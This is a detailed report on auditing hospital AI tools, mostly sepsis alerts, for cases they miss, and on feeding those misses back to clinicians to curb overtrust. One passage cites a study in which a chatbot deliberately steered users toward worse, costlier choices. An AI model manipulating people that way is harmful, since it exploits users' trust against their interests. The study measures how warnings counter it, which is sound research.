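The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota runs a random audit as part of routine laboratory work. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for the few leukaemia cells that may remain after treatment. A technologist checks and corrects every result. The laboratory then picks 14 negative results at random each month for another expert review, or 84 out of about 444 every six months.

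If the experts find more than one missed case among the 84, the laboratory starts an investigation. Seheult and colleagues calculated that if a sample passes, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all the negative results are correct. In the first six months, to November 2024, the experts found one missed case, so the sample passed.

This audit tests the software and the technologists together. The technologists had already found 13 cases that the software missed. Five of those 13 lacked CD5, a protein usually present on the cells of this leukaemia, and so did the one case that the technologists missed. One case is weak evidence, but the technologists may have trouble with the same unusual cells as the software.

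The laboratory's 95% target would be too lenient for the sepsis tool in the example, which meets it with a negative predictive value of 95.3% but misses 40% of cases. At the Mayo Clinic, about half of the samples contained leukaemia cells, so if 5% of negative results were wrong, the missed cases would be a much smaller share of all cases. A hospital should therefore set its target by deciding how many missed cases it could accept and working out the corresponding miss rate.

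Finding no missed cases is also more reassuring when the condition is common. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a large language model that checks patients' medicines for problems. The researchers randomly sampled 100 patients whom a separate safety indicator had not picked out, and could evaluate 95. The model flagged 51 of them. Clinicians confirmed a problem in 46 of the flagged patients and found none in the 44 unflagged patients.

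That result is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 7% among unflagged patients. Nearly half of all the patients studied had a problem, so at that rate the model would still have caught about 94% of cases. But if the hospital in the example found no missed cases among 44 unflagged patients, its tool's sensitivity could be as low as 52%.

A small audit cannot measure sensitivity precisely when a condition is very rare. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* covers 5,042 CT scans, 81 of which (1.6%) showed a blood clot in the lungs that doctors had not been looking for. Reviewing every scan was not feasible, so reviewers checked only 2.2% of the "negative" scans, or about 110. Even if a random sample of that size contained no clots, the remaining scans could contain more than 130, which is more than were already known.

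The staff time needed depends mostly on how long each review takes. At the Mayo Clinic, a full manual analysis took 10.5 minutes on average before the clinic adopted the software, so 84 analyses would take about 15 hours. Hospital notes take longer to read. In *Application and evaluation of the global trigger tool approach*, reviewers who searched the records of 480 older patients for harm from medicines had up to 30 minutes for each record. At that rate, two people who each reviewed the same 200 records independently would need up to 200 hours in total.

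### Reviewing more patients just below the threshold

Most missed cases may have scores just below the alert threshold. A hospital can save time by reviewing a larger share of those patients, as long as it gives each reviewed patient the right weight. Suppose that 150 of the 850 unflagged patients score just below the threshold and that the other 700 score much lower:

| Unflagged patients | Number | Reviewed | Cases found | Each reviewed patient counts as | Estimated missed cases |
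|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 150 | 50 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Much lower | 700 | 70 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 850 | 120 | 11 | | 40 |

These 120 reviews give about as precise an estimate as 190 reviews of patients chosen purely at random.

The saving depends on the tool giving most missed cases fairly high scores. If it fails in an unexpected way, for example by giving very low scores to patients with missing blood results, the missed cases will be spread among the 700. The hospital must keep sampling that group for this reason, although the estimate will depend heavily on the few cases found there.

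The audit also suggests that if the hospital lowered the threshold enough to flag the 150 patients just below it, the tool would catch about 30 more cases and raise about 120 more false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, but the number of alerts would double.

### Working back from a bad outcome

Reviewers who audit cases at random spend most of their time on patients who turn out to be healthy. They can find missed cases faster by starting with patients who came to harm and looking up the scores the tool had given them.

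An *electronic trigger* is a rule that searches records for events that often follow a missed diagnosis, such as an unexpected return to hospital, a move to intensive care or a death soon after discharge. For sepsis, a hospital could list everyone who began treatment for it within three days of leaving the emergency department. Reviewers would check whether each patient showed signs of sepsis at the first visit. They would then look up the tool's score from that visit and check whether the tool was running and whether staff could see its alerts.

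The trigger would not find the bus driver, who went to a different hospital, unless the two hospitals shared records. It would also miss patients who recovered without a diagnosis. The missed cases it finds therefore give only an upper limit on the tool's sensitivity. If the hospital in the example found eight missed cases this way, in addition to the 60 its tool caught, the tool's sensitivity would be at most 60 out of 68, or 88%, and could be far lower.

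Triggers take the least work when a person and the software both examine every patient, because a computer can then look for disagreements. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, used this approach on more than 111,000 CT scans. Their system started a review when the software reported a problem, the radiologist did not, and nobody had opened the software's result. It started only 46 reviews, 26 of which confirmed a diagnosis the radiologist had missed.

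That rule looks for human misses. A hospital would find the software's misses by reversing the rule and listing scans on which the radiologist reported a problem but the software did not. Neither version can find a problem that both the radiologist and the software missed. The same limit applies to *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, in which an Australian trauma centre ran software over 2,916 old head scans and found two small haemorrhages missing from the original reports. If the software overlooked other haemorrhages that the radiologists had missed, the centre's true miss rate was higher than those two cases suggest.

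Once reviewers have found a missed case, they can try to explain it. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes how three dermatologists and an AI expert examine cancers missed by a skin-lesion tool used in the NHS. They look at the images and the laboratory report, then decide whether the tool should never have assessed the lesion, the lesion looked unusual, or the tool performed badly. If the tool should never have assessed the lesion, the hospital might prevent similar errors by changing which patients it uses the tool on.

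Hospitals could also collect better information about the tool when somebody first reports missed or delayed care. Karraz and Shahin recommend that these reports state whether an AI tool was active, what result it gave, and whether anyone checked the patient independently after a negative result.

Reviews that start from harm can also make a tool look worse than it is. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives an invented example in which a hospital documents 80% of the cancers missed because of AI, but only 1% of those found because of it. A missed cancer often leads to a review, while nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. The 80% figure is much higher than any rate likely for sepsis, but the example shows why reviewers should not judge a tool's overall value from harmful cases alone.

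### Comparing symptoms with later disease

*Symptom-disease pair analysis* is a way to look for missed diagnoses in large databases without reading every record. Researchers pair a symptom with a disease that doctors might mistake for something harmless, such as dizziness with stroke. They can start with stroke patients and check how many had recently been sent home after a visit for dizziness, or start with people sent home after such a visit and count the strokes that follow.

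Some of those people would have had a stroke anyway, so researchers compare the first days after the visit with a later period. Suppose 10,000 unflagged patients go home with a diagnosis of inner-ear dizziness. In the first week 24 have a stroke, and after that about 4 have one each week. The roughly 20 extra strokes in the first week suggest that doctors missed a stroke or an early warning of one in those patients.

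The method takes little work once the data exist, and it can cover patients who went to another hospital if the database links their records. It counts harm but cannot identify which of the 24 patients had a detectable problem at the first visit. An early peak in sepsis would also be harder to interpret than an early peak in strokes, because a mild infection can turn into sepsis within a week of a correct diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced a similar difficulty when they used later heart attacks to identify patients whom doctors should have tested.

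### Cancers found between mammography screenings

Breast screening programmes can review *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Symptoms usually lead to the diagnosis, whatever result the software gave for the mammogram. A programme matches its screening records with a cancer registry, retrieves each woman's last screening mammogram, and checks both the software's result and whether radiologists can see the cancer on the image.

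Radiologists usually find that some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram, some showed only faint signs and others did not show at all. Those that did not show may have grown since, or the breast tissue may have hidden them. Counting all of these cancers as software errors would exaggerate how many the software could have found. Programmes also need to examine cancers found at the next screening, because a slow-growing tumour that the software missed may cause no symptoms before then.

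The method costs little per patient, but programmes have to wait for the next scheduled screening, which may be two or three years away. If the software changes in that time, the result can be out of date.

An abstract from DeepHealth, a company that sells breast-imaging software, gives a simpler count. Of 2,358 patients diagnosed with breast cancer, the software had not flagged 160, or 6.8%. The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out cancers not yet diagnosed. A review that follows every screened woman until her next mammogram would include more of these cancers.

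### Running the tool silently

Before a hospital shows alerts to staff, it can run the tool in the background and record every score, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did with the second Epic sepsis model.

In an earlier evaluation, *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2022) also ran the Dutch blood-culture tool in a hospital's live record system, for 590 emergency patients who had blood cultures. The AUROC was 0.76, close to the results from old records at other hospitals. A live test also shows whether the tool receives its data in time, which is easy to overlook when analysing old records.

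A silent run needs little extra clinical time, but it delays any benefit from the alerts. All 590 patients had cultures because a doctor had ordered them, so the silent run also did not cover infected patients whose doctors saw no reason to order a culture. A hospital can fill that gap by adding a random audit to the silent run.

Researchers also have to check when each score appeared. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that a sepsis model gave higher risk scores to only 53% of patients with sepsis when researchers counted only the predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seemed to be using doctors' tests and treatments to predict sepsis. Many evaluations count a high score after the culture order as a success, although it gives the doctor no new information. A hospital auditing missed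 cases should therefore set a deadline after which an alert would have been too late to be useful.

A silent run cannot show how staff will react. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that alerts counted in old records never fired. In real use, the first alert might lead to antibiotics, which would change the patient's later scores and the number of later alerts.

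### Keeping a comparison group

To learn how alerts affect the care of unflagged patients, a hospital needs to compare them with similar patients whose clinicians do not see the tool's results. For the Epic Sepsis Model, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) suggests comparing clinicians alone, the model alone, and clinicians with alerts, partly to learn whether the alerts find patients who are not already receiving antibiotics.

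The tool should keep calculating scores in the comparison group, so that researchers know whom it would have flagged. Suppose that each group has 1,000 patients and 100 cases, and that researchers find every case by testing everyone:

| Cases in each group | Found by staff without alerts | Found by staff with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with high scores | 42 | 57 |
| 40 with low scores | 28 | 20 |
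| Total | 70 | 77 |

The alerts help staff find seven more cases overall, but staff find eight fewer cases among patients with low scores. An audit of the second group alone would reveal the 40 missed cases but would not show that staff would normally have found more of them. The comparison still would not establish why staff found fewer. They might have overtrusted the tool or been too busy responding to alerts.

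With only 40 low-scoring cases in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 90 such cases in each group, or roughly 2,300 patients per group. Testing all of them would be expensive, so researchers might have to test only a random sample. Comparing whole wards or hospitals would help keep doctors' experience with alerts from affecting their care of patients in the group without alerts.

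Many hospitals instead compare the periods before and after launch. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* describes a 2026 study of one healthcare system. Clinicians could not see the Epic model's results from June 2023 to August 2024, but could from then until late December. The researchers compared deaths, long hospital stays, antibiotic use and the recorded rate of sepsis between the two periods. They also used models built from the earlier records to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

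Such a study is cheaper than a trial, but other changes can affect the result. The second period lasted only about four months, mostly in autumn, when infections may differ from those in the rest of the year. Alerts can also raise the recorded number of sepsis cases by prompting more tests.

Random assignment accounts for differences between seasons and patients more reliably. Critical Care Reviews' background to the SCREEN trial of a sepsis alert describes earlier evidence on whether such alerts help patients as inconsistent and often non-randomised. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* sets out a randomised non-inferiority trial of the Dutch blood-culture tool. This type of trial tests whether a new approach is no more than slightly worse than usual care. Randomised trials can measure harm directly, but they identify the cases a tool missed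 only if the researchers also test unflagged patients.

### Would an alert have changed the patient's care?

A missed case does not always lead to worse care. A doctor may already be treating an unflagged patient, or the illness may get better without treatment. Reviewers therefore need to judge what an alert would have changed and when.

In Schinkel and colleagues' 2026 protocol, reviewers judge what might have happened if doctors had followed the tool's advice and skipped a blood culture. They start with cultures that found bacteria even though the tool had estimated the chance at below 5%. They then exclude contaminated samples, in which the bacteria probably came from the skin, and patients for whom doctors would not use the tool, such as those with a suspected heart valve infection.

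Two reviewers then answer nine questions about each remaining case. Three are about antibiotics, including whether the patient would have received the wrong drug or stopped treatment too early. One is about unnecessary further tests, and three cover missed admissions, extra days in hospital and worse outcomes. The last two cover overall harm and cost. If the reviewers give opposite answers to more than two questions, two independent specialists decide.

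The method is fairly quick because reviewers read only the missed cases. About 11% of cultures find real bacteria, and the tool has previously caught more than 95% of those, so Schinkel and colleagues expect to review about 0.6% of cases. But the data include only patients who had cultures. The protocol also covers the harm from skipping tests but not the benefit to patients who avoid an unnecessary one.

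For a sepsis alert, reviewers have to imagine an extra warning instead of a missing test. They could read each record only up to the time when an alert would have been useful, without knowing what happened next. Some would see the low score the patient received, and others would see the same record with an alert added. All would say whether they would order a culture or start antibiotics.

Suppose that reviewers do this for the 9 missed cases from the random audit and for 27 similar patients without the disease:

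| | Would order a culture without an alert | Would order a culture with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 9 missed cases | 3 | 7 |
| 27 patients without the disease | 3 | 12 |

An alert would have led to a culture in 4 more of the 9 missed cases. Scaled to the whole hospital, that suggests about 17 of the estimated 38 missed cases. Alerts would also have led to cultures in 9 more of the 27 healthy patients. Reviewers who saw only the missed cases could not have counted those extra cultures.

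Even then, an earlier test might not have helped the patient. In *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2025) reviewed patients at two hospitals who had gone without a blood culture during a shortage of culture bottles. They judged that in most cases doctors had avoided the test without demonstrable harm. But doctors may have saved the bottles for the patients who needed them most, so the finding does not show that every missing culture is harmless.

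### Hindsight and disagreement among reviewers

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an event was easier to predict than it was. A reviewer who knows that a patient developed sepsis may notice every slightly fast pulse in the notes and conclude that an alert would obviously have led to treatment. She might have ignored the same pulse in a patient who recovered.

*The Case of Missed Cancers* (Chorev, 2020) found that an expert re-examining mammograms could see most of the missed cancers that AI had detected, though this does not mean that most radiologists would have noticed them during ordinary work. In a separate test, five radiologists read 120 examinations, 10 of which contained cancers that radiologists had originally missed. The AI helped three of the five detect missed cancers without causing false alerts. The second test was fairer than asking radiologists to find a cancer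 they knew was there, but cancer was still far more common than in ordinary screening.

Reviewers should therefore read the records of missed cases mixed with those of control patients, who had similar symptoms and scores but not the disease. Somebody else should prepare the records, removing the outcome and anything written after the chosen time. In their 2026 protocol, Schinkel and colleagues do not describe using controls or hiding the outcome. Their reviewers need the culture result to judge what would have been lost without it, but they could write a treatment plan before seeing it.

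Reviewers should not see the tool's score while deciding whether the patient had the disease. AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine an AI result less carefully when it supports what they already suspect. In *The fifth vital sign?*, reviewers did not see the nurse's reported level of worry when they judged whether hospital patients had been getting worse. A hospital could likewise hide a low sepsis score until reviewers have decided whether the patient had sepsis.

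Even careful reviewers disagree about the same record. In *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, nurses searched children's records for triggers, which are signs of possible harm. They agreed 75.0% of the time on whether a record contained at least one possible harmful event, but they identified exactly the same triggers in only 46.1% of records. Doctors later confirmed about half of the possible events from the first stage of review.

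Disagreement between reviewers can affect an audit as much as chance does. If one reviewer counts 5 missed cases among the 200 patients and another counts 13, the tool's estimated sensitivity is 74% by the first count and 52% by the second. A hospital should report both figures as well as the one the reviewers agree on.

Percent agreement can hide this problem when the disease is uncommon. Two reviewers who each label 5% of patients as cases at random will agree about 90% of the time, because they both call most patients healthy. Schinkel and colleagues plan to use *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance.

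Reviewers also need a way to say that the record lacks enough information. Schinkel and colleagues use a three-point scale without a neutral middle option to make reviewers reach a decision, but the reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* could label a case "nondecidable". Forcing a decision makes the results easier to count, but it can lead reviewers to record guesses as findings. For missed cases, the hospital could instead calculate sensitivity twice, once counting every uncertain patient as a case and once counting none.

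### Testing people at low risk

Reviewing old records exposes patients to little physical risk. The ethics boards at both hospitals in the Dutch project waived review of the study, and the researchers will exclude patients who have registered an objection to the use of their data. Testing a random sample of living patients is harder to justify, because most of them will not benefit.

In the example, about 191 of 200 unflagged patients do not have the disease. A reference test that wrongly gives a positive result for 2% of them would produce about four false positives alongside the nine real cases. If reviewers counted all 13 as missed cases, they would estimate a sensitivity of 52% instead of 61%, and four patients might receive treatment they did not need.

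An audit that took blood cultures from every low-risk patient could do harm, especially if doctors treated each positive result without checking for contamination. According to *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning*, between 30% and 55% of positive cultures in emergency departments are contaminated. Researchers have linked such results to longer hospital stays, unnecessary antibiotics and deaths.

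A hospital can reduce the risk by starting with a harmless check. Staff could recheck vital signs for every patient in the sample, or test blood left over from routine tests for signs of organ damage. They could then offer a more invasive test to patients with abnormal results and to a small random sample of those with normal results, weighting the results to account for the sampling. Without that random sample, staff would have to assume that the first check misses nothing.

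Patients should know when a test is mainly for the audit, and they should be able to refuse it. If frail or very ill patients refuse more often, the remaining sample may contain too few of the cases the tool missed. Even in the prostate cancer trial, about a third of the men in the placebo group never had a biopsy.

The hospital also needs a plan for the cases it finds. Reviewers who discover untreated sepsis cannot wait until a blinded study ends to tell the patient's doctor. An independent clinician can read the results as they arrive and act on urgent ones while the reviewers remain blinded to the results. For older records, the hospital should decide before the audit who will contact patients whose missed disease may still need treatment.

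## Giving clinicians feedback on missed cases

A hospital that has audited its unflagged patients may know that its sepsis tool misses about 40% of cases, while the doctors on its wards still believe that it catches 94%. Somebody has to tell them, and the news could reach a doctor in several forms:

| Form | What the doctor might receive |
|---|---|
| A figure beside a low-risk result | "About 1 in 20 patients with this result had sepsis." |
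| A periodic report | "Last quarter the tool caught 60 cases, raised 90 false alarms and missed about 38." |
| A case report | "The driver you sent home on Monday had sepsis by Wednesday. His score was 12, so there was no alert." |
| Training | Practice on old cases, including some that the tool missed |

Any of these could change what she believes about the tool, how often she checks unflagged patients, or both. The clearest experimental evidence is about training and comes from engineering.

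### Training with a tool that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail and told them to cross-check it.

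For half the students, the software raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so they could not overlook the software's misses. For the other half, the software caught all ten faults.

The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The software missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

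| | Saw misses in training | Only heard that failures could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the fault at the first miss | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the fault at the second miss | 18% | 22% |

The warning alone did little. Four in five of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the first fault the tool missed. After that one real miss, they did almost as well as the other group. But the groups were very small. After the researchers excluded one student for not following instructions, the percentages for the first miss correspond to about 8 of 10 students in the warning-only group and 2 of 11 in the other.

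Seeing misses did not make the students more careful about the software's diagnoses. About 74% accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, and the share was almost the same in both groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, by contrast, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more while the system seemed normal.

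These results bear on whether clinicians hold one opinion of a tool or judge its alerts separately from its failures to alert. If nurses behave like these students, they will look harder at patients without an alert only after learning of missed cases, however many false alarms they see. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that other research found distrust spreading from one function of a machine to another.

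Learning is probably harder on a ward than in the simulation. In the simulation, students who missed a fault were still watching when it pushed the spacecraft's oxygen or pressure out of range, and checking took them a few mouse clicks. The test came straight after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the lesson would last for months.

Other research casts more doubt on training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts are as prone to it as beginners. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias in diagnosis with a language model. In the spacecraft experiment, instructions also failed, and even the students who had seen misses overlooked nearly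 one missed fault in five. But they did far better than students who had only been warned, which suggests that training should include failures and not just describe them.

A hospital could build such training from the records of a silent run. Trainees would review old cases with the tool's scores visible and then learn the outcomes. At the rate in the example of 1,000 patients, a trainee who reviewed 20 unflagged patients would have a 38% chance of seeing no missed cases. Trainers would have to add extra missed cases and afterwards tell trainees the true rate, or trainees might overestimate how often the tool misses cases.

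### A miss rate beside the low score

A figure on the screen reaches every user at the moment of decision. In the example, about 1 in 21 unflagged patients has the disease, but that average could mislead a doctor whose patient looks ill. What she needs to know is how far a missing alert should lower her own estimate, and the answer depends heavily on the tool's sensitivity:

| Her estimate before seeing the score | Correct estimate after no alert | Her estimate if she believes the tool catches 94% |
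|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that the tool misses ill-looking patients as often as other patients with the disease. A doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance of sepsis would probably still order a blood culture if a negative result from the tool lowered her estimate to 16%, but perhaps not if it lowered it to 3%. Overtrust therefore does the most harm when the doctor already has some suspicion of the disease.

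The evidence on whether people use such figures is mixed. When Lu and Yin told people how accurate an algorithm was, people based how far they followed it on that figure instead of on how often it agreed with them. But the Danish family doctors in Huang and colleagues' experiment knew the sensitivity and specificity of their AI tool and still gave its negative results too little weight. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who understood the "defers to you" message still missed treatments.

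A brief warning can change behaviour, as a study outside medicine found. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer them towards certain choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. They followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. Yet the people who saw the warnings were no better at pointing out the manipulation, and 80% of all participants never pointed out any. If a hospital added a miss rate and then only surveyed its staff, it might similarly conclude that the figure had no effect, even if staff were testing more patients.

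Clinicians will soon stop noticing a note that appears on 850 of every 1,000 records. The hospital could show it only for the unflagged patients most likely to have sepsis. In the earlier version of the example that included fever, 22 of the 84 unflagged patients with a fever had sepsis, compared with 18 of the 766 without one. A note that about 1 in 4 patients with a fever and a low score had sepsis would appear on a tenth of the unflagged records and cover more than half of the missed cases.

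The figure also needs a range because it comes from a sample. It reflects one hospital's threshold and patients during one period.

### Periodic reports and individual cases

Hospitals that report on their alerts tend to count what happens after an alert fires. The evaluation of one sepsis project described by Strong and colleagues emphasised how often alerts led to action and how often staff completed screening and started the treatment protocol. The project also looked at deaths from sepsis. Like the feedback forms at the Stuttgart hospital, the alert figures leave out patients who weren't flagged.

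A report that included both kinds of error could look like this:

| Last 1,000 patients | Had sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 150 flagged | 60 | 90 |
| 850 unflagged (estimated from a random 200) | about 38 | about 812 |

A doctor can see from these numbers that the tool caught roughly three in five cases and that most unflagged patients were well. She would learn much less from a report on only her own patients. Suppose she saw 200 of the 1,000 patients, including 170 without an alert. About eight of those 170 had sepsis, but the audit would cover only about 40 of the 170 and would have roughly a one in seven chance of finding no missed cases. Personal reports would therefore reassure some doctors by chance.

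Experiments support such reports only indirectly. In the spacecraft study, the experimenter gave feedback after each training unit, much like a periodic report. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people followed an algorithm less after they had seen outcomes case by case. But participants in both studies had handled the cases themselves, unlike a doctor reading a quarterly summary, who may also forget it by the next shift.

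An individual case report is harder to forget. The doctor who sent the bus driver home remembers him, or at least recognises her own notes. The report should include the tool's score for him, or she will learn only about her own judgement and not about the tool.

Radiologists can discuss missed cases in their existing peer-learning meetings, where colleagues learn from missed findings instead of grading the person who missed them. These meetings will correct beliefs about software only if somebody brings the software's result for the same scan. Diagnostic feedback programmes, which tell doctors what later happened to their patients, also need to include the tool's result. Without it, doctors can learn about their own errors without changing their opinion of the tool.

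### When no alert appears

Designers can also reduce overreliance by changing when people see a machine's answer. *Cognitive forcing* means making users think before they accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs on an everyday task that included finding the main source of carbohydrate in a meal, using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

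When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with a simple explanation found the right source 8% to 9% of the time, compared with 26% to 29% for people given cognitive forcing. Forcing did not improve performance across all questions, and when the AI was wrong, people given forcing still did worse than people who had no AI. The designs that best helped people when the AI was wrong were also the ones they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that introduced one could expect complaints.

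Karraz and Shahin point out that forcing has no obvious place when no alert appears, because there is no suggestion to withhold. In their hypothetical radiology department, radiologists must write down their own assessment before opening a positive finding, but they don't have to when the software misses a nodule.

Applying the rule to every scan would solve this, and a mammography experiment suggests that the potential gain is large. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist who records her reading before seeing the AI's suggestion has already finished her search, so the suggestion can't shorten it.

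Ward staff make decisions about unflagged patients at fixed points, such as shift handover and discharge. At discharge, the record system could prompt the doctor to estimate the patient's chance of sepsis before it displays the score. At one minute each, estimates for 850 unflagged patients would take about 14 hours of doctors' time, but estimates for a random one in ten would take less than an hour and a half. The hospital could then compare the estimates with those patients' outcomes to measure overtrust directly, which few studies have done.

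Such questions should be short. In the chatbot experiment, people who had to write a reply to the warning followed the chatbot 63.0% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate with no warning. It was also not reliably different from the rate with the plain warning, so the experiment does not prove that the extra effort did harm.

The hospital's system could also alert clinicians when a patient's sepsis score stays low even though a nurse has recorded that she is worried or the patient's temperature is climbing. The alert could show how often the score misses sepsis in similar patients. This would help only patients who have already raised concern. For the rest, the simplest safeguard is a check that doesn't depend on the score, such as taking a full set of vital signs at fixed times for everyone on the ward.

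### The risk of overcorrection

A detailed account of one death can influence a doctor more than a year of figures. The doctor may decide that the tool is useless, stop responding to its alerts and order cultures for every patient. In the example, testing all 850 unflagged patients would take about 21 tests for each case found and carry the risks of contaminated cultures.

Trust falls quickly after a visible error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar spacecraft task and varied when the software first made a wrong diagnosis. Students who saw an error at the start rated the software much less trustworthy. Their trust recovered slowly over the next two half-hour blocks, while the software was right ten times in a row, but never reached the level of students who had not yet seen an error.

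The students' distrust was mostly useful. Trust fell steeply among those who saw an early error, but their behaviour changed only a little. They checked 97.4% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer over it. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 others. On a ward, where checking may mean a needle and a laboratory test, the same fall in trust could create a greater burden.

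Some people overreact to a machine's errors more than others. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research on the "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines do not make mistakes. After an error, trust fell furthest among people who thought automation either works perfectly or not at all. High expectations alone did not predict the fall. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is, possibly because they expected it to be flawless.

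In two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), helping people notice that an AI was overconfident reduced their misuse of it, but they also came to distrust its correct predictions and used it less. The combined performance of people and AI did not significantly improve. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites work by Cabitza and colleagues on second-opinion systems, in which people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and with worse consequences. If clinicians already ignore too many alerts, reports of missed cases might lead them to ignore more.

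The usual response is to show missed cases with their denominator, the number of patients checked to find them. "The tool missed these 9 patients" could describe a serious failure or a minor weakness. If the feedback instead says "Reviewers checked 200 unflagged patients and found these 9", a doctor can see that the other 191 were well. The feedback should also include the 60 cases the tool caught, so that doctors who think in all-or-none terms can see that a tool can miss many cases and still be useful.

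Giving denominators may not be enough, because people tend to remember counts better than proportions. The spacecraft experiments are more encouraging, because students who learned about misses looked harder during quiet periods without becoming more suspicious of the diagnoses. If clinicians respond the same way, reports of missed cases will lead them to check more unflagged patients without changing how they respond to alerts.

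A hospital can find out by counting both before and after the reports begin. The intended result would be a rise in testing mostly among feverish unflagged patients, since 84 tests in this group would find 22 cases, or about one in four. The reports would be harmful if staff also began to ignore correct alerts or tested everyone regardless of symptoms.

### Workload, blame and lawsuits

Every form of feedback takes up clinicians' time. Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that asking clinicians to catch the errors of AI systems moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already at the limits of their time and attention. Showing a miss rate on the screen could also shift responsibility to doctors if the hospital treated the warning as fulfilling its own duty. Staff who learn that 1 in 4 feverish patients with a low score has sepsis also need enough laboratory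 capacity and nursing time to act on that information.

A case report that names the doctor will read like an accusation unless it describes what the tool contributed. She would find it easier to take in the lesson about the software if cases were sent from outside her chain of management and discussed by ward.

Records also influence decisions before anything has gone wrong. In their chest X-ray experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file in some sessions and deleted in another. When the AI wrongly called an image abnormal, radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up 86.0% of the time if the result was kept and 80.5% if it was not. The difference is small and comes from very few readers, but it is consistent with radiologists fearing that a saved result would contradict them. A saved low score could have the opposite effect, because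 it would support a doctor's decision not to test.

Bernstein also led a study of how jurors might see such cases, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists facing lawsuits over missed findings. For a missed brain bleed, the results were:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
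|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The *false omission rate* is the share of negative results that are wrong, like the 1 in 21 in the example. Bernstein suggests that people sympathise more once they know that AI makes mistakes, so publishing this rate could help a doctor in court when she and the tool both missed a case. The study did not test a radiologist who knew the rate and still did not check further, and jurors might judge her more harshly.

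Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the tool's output may also help. In a related experiment reported by AJMC (2026), a US healthcare journal, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had rejected an AI's finding of a brain bleed. Among jurors told that the radiologist had seen the AI's result from the start, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. Real jurors hear both sides and deliberate, so the percentages may be different in a trial.

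### Who has to look, and who has to tell

Official guidance concentrates on what a tool shows the clinician. According to Toro-Tobon, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. AHRQ describes the clinician as "the final filter" and warns that people are not reliable enough for the role. Clinician review does little for patients the tool fails to flag, because there is usually nothing to approve or filter.

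Strong and colleagues note that the FDA's guiding principles on transparency emphasize how well clinicians and AI perform together. US hospitals are not required to follow these principles. US device law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, but someone must first know about the injury and suspect the device, and most missed cases meet neither condition. Many tools are also outside these rules. Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments and that these are often unregulated, whereas diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software.

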